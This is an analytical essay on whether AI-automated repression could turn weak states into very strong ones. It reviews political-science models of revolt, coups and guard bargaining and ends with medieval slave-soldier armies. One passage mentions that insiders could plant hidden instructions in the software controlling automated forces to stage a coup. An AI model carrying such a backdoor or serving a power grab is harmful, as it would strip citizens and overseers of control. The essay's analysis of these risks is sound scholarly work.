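# Whether automated repression could turn weak states into very strong ones

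## The claim, and the ways a state depends on people

Repression is a government's use of surveillance, censorship, arrest and, as a last resort, violence to stop its opponents from organising against it or removing it. It has always required a great many people to listen to phone calls, make arrests, police protests and fire when ordered. In automated repression, machines do some of this work. Cameras match faces in a crowd against a list, software deletes posts, and drones follow marches. The degree of automation varies, and so far machines do much more of the watching than of the arresting.

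One argument about automated repression joins two claims. The claim of weakness is that a state that relies on people is vulnerable because they can refuse, and that it may become more vulnerable than usual while AI is spreading. The claim of strength is that once machines carry out the repression, the state becomes very strong and very hard to remove. Together, the claims imply that an oppressed population could still win, but only for a limited period.

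Either claim could hold without the other. A state might go from ordinary vulnerability to great strength without weakening first, or it might weaken and never recover. Most writers on the subject defend only one of the claims or treat them as alternatives.

### Who makes which claim

Much of the discussion draws on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives only in a corridor between two extremes, where the power of the state and the power of society roughly balance. The extremes are the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the "despotic" one, which is strong enough to crush society. "Leviathan" was Hobbes's name for the sovereign.

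Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, give several reasons why the path between a despotic state and an absent one is narrow. State and society both keep trying to gain power. The point of balance depends on a country's history and culture, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions. New technology can also shift the balance from outside. They cite Van Noort's (2004) argument that factory employment strengthened ordinary people against autocrats by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. In their view, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, could push a society off the path on either side. Cheap surveillance leads towards a despotic state. If the technology spreads faster among individuals and private groups than through government, the state loses control and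 risks becoming absent. They do not argue that a society would slide one way first and then the other.

Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had come closer to describing a sequence two years earlier, in the second part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. He argues that liberal governments weaken relative to the rest of society because private firms adopt AI faster than public agencies do, and because a liberal constitution limits what the government may do with it. He imagines a nearly perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would protect an American defendant from it, but most private organisations would face no such limit. Hammond expects that governments that find AI eroding their authority will then be tempted to respond with totalitarian controls.

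That is the closest version of the whole argument, in which states weaken first and become strong afterwards. The third part of the Foundation for American Innovation series gives dates. In the early 2030s of Hammond's scenario, American tax revenue falls as income moves from labour to capital and AI accountants complicate everyone's returns, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, and regulators can enforce only a small fraction of their rules. General-purpose robots arrive in the second half of that decade. This order fits the argument, since the software that overwhelms tax offices comes some years before the robots that could replace police. But the ending does not fit, because the weak states mostly stay weak until others take them over. After 2040, Hammond's countries become police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, or open societies with highly automated governments, and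 the strong ones conquer their failed neighbours.

Hammond's reasons for expecting weakness apply mainly to liberal governments, with their courts, procurement rules and bills of rights. A dictatorship has fewer of these to slow it down. Hammond notes that China's leaders watched the internet-assisted revolts in Egypt and Tunisia and tightened their own controls, while weaker states fell into crisis. Weakness is therefore most plausible for liberal governments, which repress least, and for autocracies too poor or disorganised to police the technology. It is least plausible for rich and competent autocracies, which are also best placed to automate repression.

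The claim that automated repression would make states strong has more defenders. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that governments treat their citizens tolerably largely because they need them. Without that need, governments would have less reason to treat citizens well, even in a country that still held elections. One of their main examples is the security apparatus. A state that could predict unrest and stop it early would remove the threat of revolt, which has constrained governments for millennia. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more bluntly that a dictator with an army and police force of wholly loyal drones and robots could suppress uprisings and so cement his power. Neither work includes a stage in which the state first becomes weaker.

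Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues for the opposite order, in which states bring AI into their basic functions for efficiency and control and then find that they cannot govern it. On this view, authoritarian states are as exposed as democracies. Even if this is right, it offers little comfort to protesters, because the power that Veitch sees leaving the state goes to technology companies and autonomous software, and none of it has to reach the population.

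### What people can withhold

Popular leverage is what ordinary people can make a ruler concede by withholding something the ruler needs. How much of that leverage machines could remove depends on what those people were providing.

Soldiers and police provide obedience, but they can defect by standing aside, deserting or changing sides. Kulveit and colleagues see two resulting restraints on government. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population its security forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers or whole units can also refuse a particular order. Rulers have long partly avoided these restraints by recruiting enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they police. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an internet forum, suggests that autonomous weapons would allow the same thing at scale.

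A machine that replaces a police officer has to recognise faces, but it also has to get into buildings, tell a wanted man from his cousin, and restrain a struggling person without killing him. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reported that Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but had no authority to arrest anyone. Soldiers may be easier to replace in one respect, since killing people takes less dexterity than arresting them. But an army of drones needs electricity, spare parts and repair crews, and the crews can refuse to work. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, another forum essay, accepts this but argues that a government that needs fewer people for policing and war has fewer people whose refusal can constrain it. That seems right, but a hundred technicians who know the drones can't fly without them might have more bargaining power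 than ten thousand conscripts.

A state depends on informants and officials for information and effort. An informant can keep quiet or invent things. An official can lose a file, go easy on a neighbour, or tell the capital that all is well in a town close to riot. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber quotes, holds that Beijing has been able to suppress dissent more because of millions of informers and spies than because of cameras or AI. An automated system that replaced them would have to detect what people say at home and what they plan to do, which is much harder than tracking their phones.

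Replacing the official, or at least watching him, looks more feasible, and there is a precedent. Hammond describes a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so they could compare places before and after they were connected. They found that the government's growing ability to monitor its distant agents was an important driver of the bureaucracy's growth. Where monitoring was expensive, the state stayed small and ran on personal trust. AI could make monitoring cheaper again, but some of the old problem would remain because officials supply much of the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that a local official under pressure to show "stability" will suppress alerts, and one under pressure to show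 "vigilance" will inflate them, so the leader sees a precise number that is still distorted.

Workers and taxpayers provide the state's money and, in wartime, many of its soldiers. They can strike, evade taxes or dodge conscription. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that the state's need for labour, taxes and military service pushed it towards more inclusive institutions, and on work showing that even ordinary tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance. Strikes also take organisation, so autocrats restrict the groups that could organise them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* notes that the Chinese Communist Party tightly regulates and represses unions, organised religion and other associations.

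This dependence is the hardest to end by machine, because the machines would have to produce most of what the economy produces. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers what would follow if they did. Output, innovation and military power would no longer depend on the size of a country's population. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to pay for a basic income for the workers they had displaced. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Even without AI, a government that lives on oil revenue can already forgo much of its people's taxes, and such "rentier states" tend to answer less to their citizens.

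The two sides in a long exchange of comments under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* also disagree about how much a ruler needs from the population. One side holds that a state which wants only mines, power stations and robot factories can ignore what the locals think of it. The other replies that no practical number of robots can protect a mine from a population determined to wreck it, unless the state is willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Both may be right, in which case the answer depends on what the ruler wants and how much killing the ruler will order. A ruler who wants only copper may not need the inhabitants' cooperation, but one who wants them to run a modern economy still does.

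A state can end one of these dependencies without ending the others. A government could automate its police and still face a general strike. An oil monarchy can do without taxpayers and still fall if its soldiers desert. The full claim of strength holds only if a government escapes every dependence that could bring it down, which is much harder than buying surveillance cameras.

### Strong in what sense?

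"Strong" and "weak" can refer to at least three things: state capacity, the ruler's security and popular leverage. State capacity is a state's ability to tax, administer, gather information and enforce across its territory. The ruler's security is the chance that the person or group in charge stays in charge. Popular leverage can fall at the same time as either of the other two.

Suppose a government replaces half its army with drones under a single command system. It can now put down an uprising in a province its troops could hardly reach, so its capacity has grown. The dismissed soldiers can no longer refuse orders, so popular leverage has shrunk. Yet the ruler may be in more danger than before, because a plotter who would have to persuade many officers in a human army might need only one password to control the drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated forces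 could make coups more likely, because an insider might plant hidden instructions in the controlling software, or an attacker might take it over from outside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have examined that danger at length.

The drones are a new version of the old guard problem. A force strong enough to protect a ruler from the people is also strong enough to bargain with the ruler or remove him. To manage this problem, rulers often give up some capacity. By Pei's account, which Weber summarises, the Chinese party keeps several rival security agencies so that it doesn't have to rely on any one of them. This uses a lot of labour and invites turf wars, but it makes the leadership safer.

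For the same reason, a rise in repression is poor evidence of what is happening to the people's leverage. According to an analysis in Fortune (2026), when a dictator opens up the economy, the officials and officers around him fear losing influence to newcomers. If these insiders are strong enough to threaten a coup, he may crack down on the opposition to reassure them. Such a crackdown is evidence that the ruler fears his own colleagues, and the population may be no more threatening than before.

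State capacity also has several parts. Drones add to a state's power to hurt people, but they do not give it a land register or a working tax office. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, whose 26 largely self-governing cantons share a dependable legal order, with Afghanistan, where mountains and clan loyalties have kept the state weak. A fleet of armed drones would make a government in Kabul more dangerous to its opponents but not much better at governing.

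### Before the protest and during it

Preventive repression uses surveillance, censorship and arrests to stop opposition before it can organise. Reactive repression uses force against a protest or revolt already under way. A machine would need very different capabilities for each.

Preventive repression requires finding a few real threats in a large population. Anastasopoulos and Lian use arithmetic to show why this is hard. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and judges 99 per cent of both the threatening and the harmless correctly. It will find nearly all of the ten but also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in a thousand is worth pursuing. Following up every flag wastes police time and makes enemies, while raising the threshold lets real opponents through. A system that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000 would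 produce about ten false alarms in the same million, so their claim that no amount of computing power can solve the problem is too strong. A government may also not care about the innocent people it picks up, at least until there are enough of them to be angry together. The paper's other reasons are stronger: people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials distort the information it receives.

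Once opponents are protesting in the street, the government no longer has to find them. It needs a lot of force quickly, and soldiers and police must decide whether to obey. Using force against crowds is also the work that machines are furthest from taking over. Street cameras did not stop the protests that broke out in Iran in January 2026, the largest since 1979. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. A state can thus automate most of its prevention and still depend on armed men when prevention fails. Good prevention makes such failures rarer, but it may also leave the ruler less sure of what those men will do.

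### Four questions for any case

*Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* closes by asking, among other things, how many people must cooperate for a government to use force. The question applies to a medieval sultanate as well as to a modern police state.

1. Who had to obey? The answer is rarely "the people" in general. It may be a few regiments in the capital, or the tax collectors, or the workers in one export industry.
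2. Could the ruler replace them? Foreigners, slaves and oil money have all served as substitutes, long before any machine did, and each brought dependencies of its own.
3. Who gained leverage from the change? What conscripts lose may go to the ruler, but it may also go to the new guards, to a foreign supplier or to the people who maintain the equipment.
4. How fast did it change? If a ruler replaces people over decades, those who are losing leverage have time to notice and to use what they have left. Formal models of revolt and bargaining give reasons to think that the change could instead come suddenly.

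## Why the change could be sudden

Suppose a regime has 100 units of force and needs 70 of them to put down a serious revolt. Of these units, m are machines and the other H = 100 − m are soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If a share s of these people refuses, the regime has 100 − sH units left, so it survives if s is at most 30/H.

With no machines, the regime can lose 30 per cent of its people. With 30 machines it can lose 43 per cent, with 50 it can lose 60 per cent, and with 70 it can lose all of them. Later machines raise this share more than earlier ones. The first ten add about three percentage points, while the ten that take it from 60 to 70 machines add 25. Even so, the share rises without a sudden jump unless people tend to refuse together.

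### Why people refuse together

The standard account comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978). Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must be rioting before he joins. In Granovetter's example, one person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold of 0% and will break a window unprompted, the next has a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. The first person's broken window brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold is 2% instead of 1%, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins him. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

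More generally, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r is the share already rioting, then the share rioting in the next round is F(r). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Guards fit this model well. A soldier who refuses orders alone may face a firing squad, but probably won't if his whole battalion refuses too. Kuran (1991) argues in *Now out of Never* that such a cascade surprises almost everyone, as it did in East Germany in 1989, partly because people who privately dislike a government hide it in public. This makes the government look invincible to others who also dislike it. If enough of them lose their fear, open opposition can grow very quickly.

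If refusals either stop at a handful or spread through nearly the whole force, the intermediate figures of 43 and 60 per cent hardly matter. A full cascade brings the regime down whether it has 10 machines or 69, but no cascade can do so once it has 70. A government could therefore automate two-thirds of its force without becoming any safer from a general mutiny, and then become safe by buying the last few machines it needs to reach 70.

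Real forces are less tidy than this. Suppose that 40 of the original 100 would never refuse. A ruler who replaces the unreliable people first is secure with only 30 machines, because 30 machines and 40 loyalists make up the 70 needed. The change is still sudden, but it comes much earlier. However, the ruler has to know who the loyalists are, and guards can hide their opinions. Machines may also discourage refusal before there are enough of them to win alone. A soldier who sees drones guarding the palace has less reason to think a mutiny would succeed, so his threshold for refusing rises.

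Cascades may also be less sensitive to small changes in the group than Granovetter's square suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave reduces this sensitivity, probably because someone acts before his threshold has been reached and brings the crowd up to the next person's threshold. This weakens the idea that one person's character decides whether a regime survives, but it doesn't move the break at 70, which comes from how much force the regime has left.

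We shouldn't expect thresholds to predict when a revolution will happen. One attempt, *China at the Tipping Point* (*Journal of Democracy*, January 2013), argued that the Chinese regime's resilience was approaching its limits and that thresholds and cascades might help explain what came next. It acknowledged differences from East Germany, including China's more skilful police and faster-growing economy. Almost fourteen years later, the Communist Party is still in power.

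### A few people who can switch it off

So far we have assumed that the machines run by themselves. Suppose instead that they need a small team of technicians who add no force of their own, and that the machines stop if the technicians refuse to work.

| Machines | Share of soldiers and police the regime can lose | Force left if all soldiers and police refuse | Force left if only the technicians refuse |
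|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 43% | 30 | 70 |
| 50 | 60% | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 100% | 70 | 30 |

Once the regime has more than 30 machines, the technicians can bring it down even if every soldier obeys. The soldiers can also bring it down on their own until it has 70 machines, when they lose that power and the technicians keep it.

This gives one reason why a state might become weaker before it becomes stronger. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance of a general mutiny and, separately, a 2 per cent chance that the technicians walk out. With up to 30 machines, only a mutiny would bring down the state, so the yearly risk is 5 per cent. With 31 to 69 machines, either event would bring it down, and the risk rises to 6.9 per cent. With 70 or more, only a walkout would, and the risk drops to 2 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the risk will rise and then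 fall whenever a state starts to depend on a new group before it stops depending on the old one.

The technicians' power depends on how long the machines can run without them. If a fleet of drones can fly for three months on its existing parts and software, the ruler has three months to hire foreign replacements. A ruler can also pay a hundred technicians far more generously than a hundred thousand soldiers, and watch them more closely. The example assumes that the machines always obey, which may not be true of AI systems that can refuse orders.

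### When both sides have the technology

In the threshold example, only the ruler gets new tools. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a technology that helps both the government and its opponents, as mobile phones do.

The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, which has a probability S(r) of stopping the opposition before it can organise. The opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into mobilising. If prevention fails, the opposition brings the government down with probability G(p), so the chance of downfall is [1 − S(r)] × G(p). Holding power is worth 1 to the government, and bringing it down is worth 1 to the opposition. Effort lowers each side's payoff, but lowers it less when the level of technology, t, is higher. The two sides choose at the same time because neither can see clearly what the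 other is doing.

The government and its opponents respond to each other in opposite ways. If the government expects more effort from the opposition, it gains more from prevention because there is more to prevent. Economists call the opposition's effort a strategic complement to the government's. The opposition gains less from organising if it expects more prevention, because the police will probably break up the group before it achieves anything. The government's effort is therefore a strategic substitute for the opposition's.

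Better technology therefore pushes the government towards more prevention, both because prevention is easier and because the government expects opponents to be more active. The effect on opponents is mixed, since organising is easier but more likely to fail. Dragu and Lupu's first main result is that better technology always increases both preventive repression and the chance that the government stops the opposition early. This holds even for a technology that helps only the opposition, because the government reacts to the stronger threat.

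The paper's second result is that the chance of downfall does not always move in one direction as t increases. In its worked example, S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the two efforts cost r²/2t and p²/2t. Neither side wants to change its choice when r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), so the chance of downfall is t/(1 + t²)². The figures below come from putting values of t into these formulas.

| Technology (t) | Government effort (r) | Opposition effort (p) | Chance of downfall |
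|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |

Here a rise in t alone makes the state first weaker and then much stronger. The chance of downfall peaks at t = √(1/3), or about 0.58. Dragu and Lupu describe this peak as the point beyond which fear of repression leads the opposition to cut its effort, but in their formulas the opposition's effort keeps rising until t = 1. The chance of downfall starts to fall before then because prevention is growing faster than mobilisation.

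They also consider a delay in the government's adoption of new technology. They write that activists often see the use of a new tool before government bureaucracies do. They treat this as a separate case in which only the opposition's costs fall, but the worked example can also take a different level of technology for each side. If the government's level is a and the opposition's is b, the chance of downfall is b/(1 + ab)². When both start at 0.5, the chance is 32 per cent. It rises to 44 per cent if the opposition doubles its level first, then falls to 25 per cent when the government catches up. When both start at 1, the same head start lowers the chance from 25 per cent to 22 per cent, because the government responds with much more prevention, and the chance falls to 8 per cent once the government catches up. A head start for the opposition therefore weakens the state only if the state's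 surveillance was fairly poor to begin with.

A government that can pick its technologies may avoid the weak phase. In Dragu and Lupu's model, it blocks tools that only help people organise and admits those that only help it watch them. If technology helps only the government, the chance of downfall in the worked example is 1/(1 + t)², which falls from the start as t rises. Dragu and Lupu name China and Russia as countries with well-developed means of controlling technology at home.

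This result depends heavily on several assumptions. The hump depends on the particular formulas, and in the general model the chance of downfall may rise, fall or do both. The model assumes that the opposition decides as one body, so nobody holds back in the hope that others will take the risk. It also assumes that surveillance never turns a contented citizen into an opponent. Technology doesn't help the government once a protest is under way, because G depends only on the opposition's effort. Armed machines would lower G directly, so in this respect the model probably understates how much full automation would help a ruler.

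Dragu and Lupu's evidence in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, a shorter piece for general readers, is consistent with the model but does not test it. In 2011, Egyptian activists organised online under a government that was poor at digital surveillance. The Sisi government learned from this and built far-reaching surveillance, and for ten years Egypt had no protest movement on the scale of the Arab Spring. But Egyptian security forces also killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013, so it is hard to say how much of the quiet since then is due to digital surveillance.

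In this model, prevention grows smoothly. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019) describes a more abrupt change, which results from the ruler's choice. Rulers who can repress political action completely do so, while rulers of moderate capacity may prefer to let supporters and opponents compete openly, even when their security forces are reliable. Slantchev and Matush conclude that even a moderate change in the capacity to repress can drastically reverse policy. An opposition party might operate legally for years under a ruler of moderate capacity, then be banned after the security forces receive one round of new equipment.

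### What the guards can ask for

Dragu and Lupu treat the security forces only as a cost, which leaves out the guard problem. David Hume wrote that a sultan or emperor might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Svolik (2012) quotes this remark at the start of *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*.

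Moral hazard arises when someone hires an agent who has different interests and whom he cannot fully control. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) applies the idea to armies. When a dictator faces mass, organised and possibly violent opposition, only the military can defeat it, so the generals demand independence and a say in policy, and threaten to intervene if the civilian leaders break the resulting bargain. In the model, intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses is moderate, and Svolik's data from many countries support this.

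A coup is more likely when the popular threat to a ruler is moderate than when it is small or overwhelming. A ruler who faces little threat can keep the army small, and one who faces an overwhelming threat will give the generals most of what they ask for. When the threat is moderate, the army is strong enough to stage a coup and the ruler is still tempted to refuse its demands. Automated repression could therefore raise or lower the risk of a coup. If cameras and censorship software reduce an overwhelming popular threat to a moderate one, the ruler may start refusing the demands of generals who can still remove him. If they reduce a moderate threat to almost nothing, the generals have little bargaining power left.

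Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model the agencies that watch and arrest opponents. Beyond their pay, agents can profit through "politics", using their influence to take part of what the ruler gains from power, or through "corruption", enriching themselves without reducing the ruler's gains. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive, and both he and his agents are better off, when politics is the only option. Even though corruption takes nothing from the ruler directly, opportunities for it distract the agents from stopping threats.

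Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, model a related problem. A ruler gives a security chief a budget B. The chief spends S on protection and keeps the rest, and the ruler cannot see how much he keeps. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the chief's competence. If it falls, the chief loses a share γ of what he kept, and the remainder is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank. His best choice is S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or nothing if that is negative. So even a chief who would lose everything spends only half the budget on protection. With a budget of 0.6 and a competence of 1, that chief spends 0.3. A chief with a fifth of his takings safe abroad spends 0.175, and one with two-fifths safe spends nothing.

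This matters for the 100 units of force, which should include only units that would actually turn up. Dragu and Gieczewski point to the Russian army, which most experts expected to overpower Ukraine quickly in 2022 and which performed far below what its budget suggested. Automation might close some of the gap between force on paper and force in use, because drones can't sell their fuel as soldiers can, although the officers who buy the drones can still inflate the invoices.

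Dragu and Gieczewski's argument is also relevant to the transition. Guards who expect machines to replace them have less to lose from the ruler's fall. If this has the same effect as a lower γ, they will put less into protecting him and more into their savings while he is still buying the machines. Dragu and Gieczewski do not consider automation, so this is a small extension of their argument.

### A promise the ruler cannot make

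A ruler who is about to become much stronger could, in principle, buy off everyone who might move against him first. But he would have to keep most of his promises later, when he no longer needs to. James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995 as a cause of war between states. Robert Powell later showed that it arises in many kinds of conflict when power shifts fast enough, and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built their theory of revolution and democracy on it.

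Suppose that citizens have a 0.3 chance of winning a revolt now and no chance later. Control of the state is worth 1 per period, and 11 periods remain, including the present one. The citizens lose 0.1 by revolting, whether or not they win. On average, a revolt is worth 0.3 × 11 − 0.1 = 3.2 to them and leaves the ruler with 0.7 × 11 = 7.7. Both sides would do slightly better if the ruler gave the citizens 3.25 over time and kept 7.75. But he can hand over at most 1 today, and the other 2.25 would have to come after the citizens could no longer threaten him. They have no reason to believe he would hand it over, so they revolt because 3.2 is more than the 1 they can count on.

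The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the citizens' chance falls next period to some number q instead of to zero, they can still extract 10q − 0.1 then, the value of a revolt with ten periods left. Added to the 1 that the ruler can pay today, this reaches 3.2 as long as q is at least 0.23. A ruler whose advantage grows in small steps from year to year can therefore prevent a revolt by paying the citizens each period. He cannot do so if going from 69 machines to 70 will cut their chance to zero and everyone knows it.

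The limit of 1 also assumes that nothing the ruler gives today will keep its value. He might offer something more durable, such as money held abroad or a share in the control of the machines. Acemoglu and Robinson's answer is democracy, because the right to vote outlasts the protest that won it. That works less well if the ruler will soon be able to overrule the voters by force, because the vote is then another promise he could break.

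A ruler's officers also have reason to distrust him. A colonel who expects drones to replace his regiment knows that any pension will depend on the goodwill of a ruler who no longer needs him. To stage a coup, he has to persuade far fewer people than a revolutionary does, and they are already armed. If people expect to lose their chance to remove the ruler, a coup may therefore be more likely than a popular uprising.

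### Why citizens may let the chance pass

The 3.2 belongs to the citizens as a whole, but each of them decides alone. One more protester barely changes the chance of winning, but could lose an eye or spend ten years in prison. If the revolt succeeds, those who stayed at home will enjoy the new government too. This collective action problem can keep people at home even if all of them would be glad to see the ruler go.

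Citizens will also not be told when the window for revolt will close. Suppose they believe that another year of organising would raise their chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4 if the window is still open. A revolt next year would then be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9, so they should wait if they are more than 82 per cent sure that it will be open. If the ruler also pays them 1 this year to stay quiet, being 57 per cent sure is enough. A ruler who cannot buy peace permanently may therefore still be able to buy the one year he needs. He will also have good reason to hide his progress, or to persuade his opponents that the window has already closed.

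Some people now argue that the time in which popular uprisings can succeed is running out. In one version, from an internet forum in 2026, crowds have beaten soldiers in the past because a soldier can shoot only so many people before the rest reach him and take his weapon. As the crowd grows, people inside the regime see that it might lose and change sides, which makes its defeat more likely. According to this argument, artificial general intelligence would prevent both, because the regime could replace any drones the crowd destroyed and use surveillance to find organisers early, and no crowd would be large enough to win. Strikes would also fail because machines would do the work. Even if people voted for a basic income, it would last only as long as those in power chose to pay it.

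In the example's terms, this describes a regime with well over 70 machines, no technicians who might refuse, and an economy that also runs without workers. The conclusion largely follows for that regime. But we can't tell from the argument how close any actual government is to that point, and a government that has automated half its force is still vulnerable to a general mutiny. The argument also doesn't imply that now is an unusually good time to revolt, because people's power could be about to shrink without having grown first.

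### Whether the state weakens first

For a state to go from weak to very strong, something must first weaken it. The best-supported reason this might happen is that opponents may adopt new tools sooner than governments do. Dragu and Lupu model this and use Egypt as an illustration, though their model also implies that a competent surveillance state may never pass through a weak phase. A higher risk of a coup could also weaken the state. Svolik supports this with a model and cross-country data, but the data concern human armies, and applying the findings to automation is an inference.

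Dragu and Gieczewski's formula and the commitment problem both suggest that guards who foresee their replacement would steal more, work less or move against the ruler early, but the evidence for this is only theoretical. The guards may not foresee it, because a government can bring in machines as helpers, promise that no one will lose his job, and stop recruiting. If the force shrinks through retirement, there may never be a moment when its members feel they must act together. The period when soldiers and technicians overlap is also inferred only from arithmetic, and a ruler can shorten it by training spare technicians before he relies on the machines.

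The effects of lost jobs and taxes are more conjectural. Hammond's account of falling American tax revenue is a scenario and isn't based on a formal model of revolt. Unemployment may leave many people angry and with time to protest, but they can no longer strike. Falling wages reduce income tax revenue, yet a government that owns the data centres, or can tax the few firms that do, might have more money than before and depend on fewer people for it.

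## Slave soldiers and imperial officials before 1500

Most medieval rulers needed local landholders and tribal leaders to bring armed men to their wars and to help assess and tax what the land produced. A ruler who bought soldiers abroad could do without the landholders' men, and one with trained officials could do without their help with taxes. Caliphs and Chinese emperors had such substitutes centuries before the kings of Western Europe did, so it is possible to compare what happened to the rulers, their states and the people they had stopped relying on, who were mainly local notables. Peasants had less leverage to lose, although they paid for both the soldiers and the officials.

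### Buying an army

The first caliphs, who led the Muslim community after Muhammad's death in 632, relied on armies of Arab tribesmen. *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Stasavage 2020) describes how these men lived in garrison cities and drew their pay from local taxes, so the caliph had little direct control and had to govern by consultation. The Abbasid dynasty, which took power in 750, relied at first on troops from Khurasan in north-eastern Iran, who had their own commanders and demands. In 811 two Abbasid brothers went to war over the throne and split the army between them. A third brother, al-Mu'tasim, later began buying young Turkic slaves from the Central Asian steppe. When he became caliph in 833, he made them the core of his army. In 836 he moved the capital from Baghdad to Samarra, partly because the new troops kept fighting with the townspeople.

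Rulers from Egypt to northern India copied the system. The Arabic word for a slave soldier, *mamluk*, means "owned". Islamic law forbade the enslavement of free Muslims, so dealers bought or captured boys beyond the frontier. The buyer converted them to Islam and had them trained for years in riding and archery. In the later Egyptian version, he freed them when their training ended.

A landholder called to war could bargain with the ruler by bringing fewer men than he had promised, going home early or asking for a tax exemption in return. The ruler replaced such men with mamluks, who at first could not bargain because they had no estates and depended on their master for rank and pay. Mamluks also had no relatives in the crowds they might have to clear from the streets of Baghdad.

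Al-Mu'tasim needed money to buy, feed and pay his slave soldiers. Stasavage estimates that in 850 the Abbasid caliph collected about 7 per cent of what southern Iraq produced, while English and French kings in about 1300 collected around 1 per cent of their countries' output. Few European kings could have afforded an army like al-Mu'tasim's.

### Why European kings lasted longer

Blaydes and Chaney (2013) argue in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* that differences in how rulers recruited their armies set Western Europe and the Islamic world on different political paths. They compared the average length of rulers' reigns in the two regions over the centuries before 1500. The averages were similar in the eighth century, but Christian kings later came to stay in power longer than Muslim sultans.

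*Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned online comparison that uses their data, puts the average reign in the Islamic world at about 16 years in 1000 and about 11 in 1800, while European reigns averaged between 15 and 18 years throughout. On these figures, the gap was small in 1000, around when historians who speak of a "feudal revolution" place it, and had grown to between four and seven years by 1800.

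Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap to the bargaining power that each kind of army gave local notables. A European king who could not pay a standing army granted land in return for military service. This gave his barons their own armed men, whom he might have to fight if he broke the agreement. Kings and barons learned to bargain, and some of their bargains led to charters and parliaments. A king who accepted limits gave his barons less reason to overthrow him. A sultan with mamluks did not need to bargain with the notables, so they never became strong enough to restrain him. His soldiers were strong enough, but they were more likely to replace him than to demand a parliament. Blaydes and Chaney suggest that this may be why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament helped remove one king and set limits on the next, happened in England and not in Egypt.

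If this explanation is right, a ruler who frees himself from his subjects may end up less secure than one who still has to negotiate with them. But the explanation has several problems.

Historians object to the word "feudal". Many medievalists doubt that there was ever a single feudal system, because lords held land on varied terms that later lawyers made look tidier than they were. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept* uses Blaydes and Chaney's paper as an example of how hard it is for social scientists and historians to work together. The objection to the label is fair, but the argument requires only that kings depended on men with land and soldiers of their own, as many kings in Western Europe did.

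Rules of succession are a more serious rival explanation. In much of Western Europe, the custom of the eldest son inheriting the throne spread during the same centuries. In many Muslim dynasties, a ruler's brothers, uncles and sons could all claim the throne, which gave each of them a reason to end his reign early. There is evidence from China that succession arrangements matter, since Chen and Lin (2026) found in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* that rulers who had appointed a successor were less likely to be killed. Invasion also shortened reigns, and the Islamic world suffered more than Western Europe from the Turkish and Mongol conquests.

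Causation may also run the other way, since a ruler who feels unsafe has more reason to buy foreign guards. Al-Mu'tasim built up his corps of slave soldiers after a civil war. Stasavage dates the end of the caliphs' government by consultation to the late seventh century, when the caliph Mu'awiya named his son as successor, about 150 years before slave soldiers became the core of the army. So mamluks can't have caused that change, though they may have made it harder to reverse.

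### The guards take the throne

In 861, Turkish soldiers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, al-Mu'tasim's son. Four more caliphs reigned over the next nine years as rival factions of soldiers fought over the throne and the payroll. The caliphs regained power for a time, but from 945 they no longer controlled their provinces.

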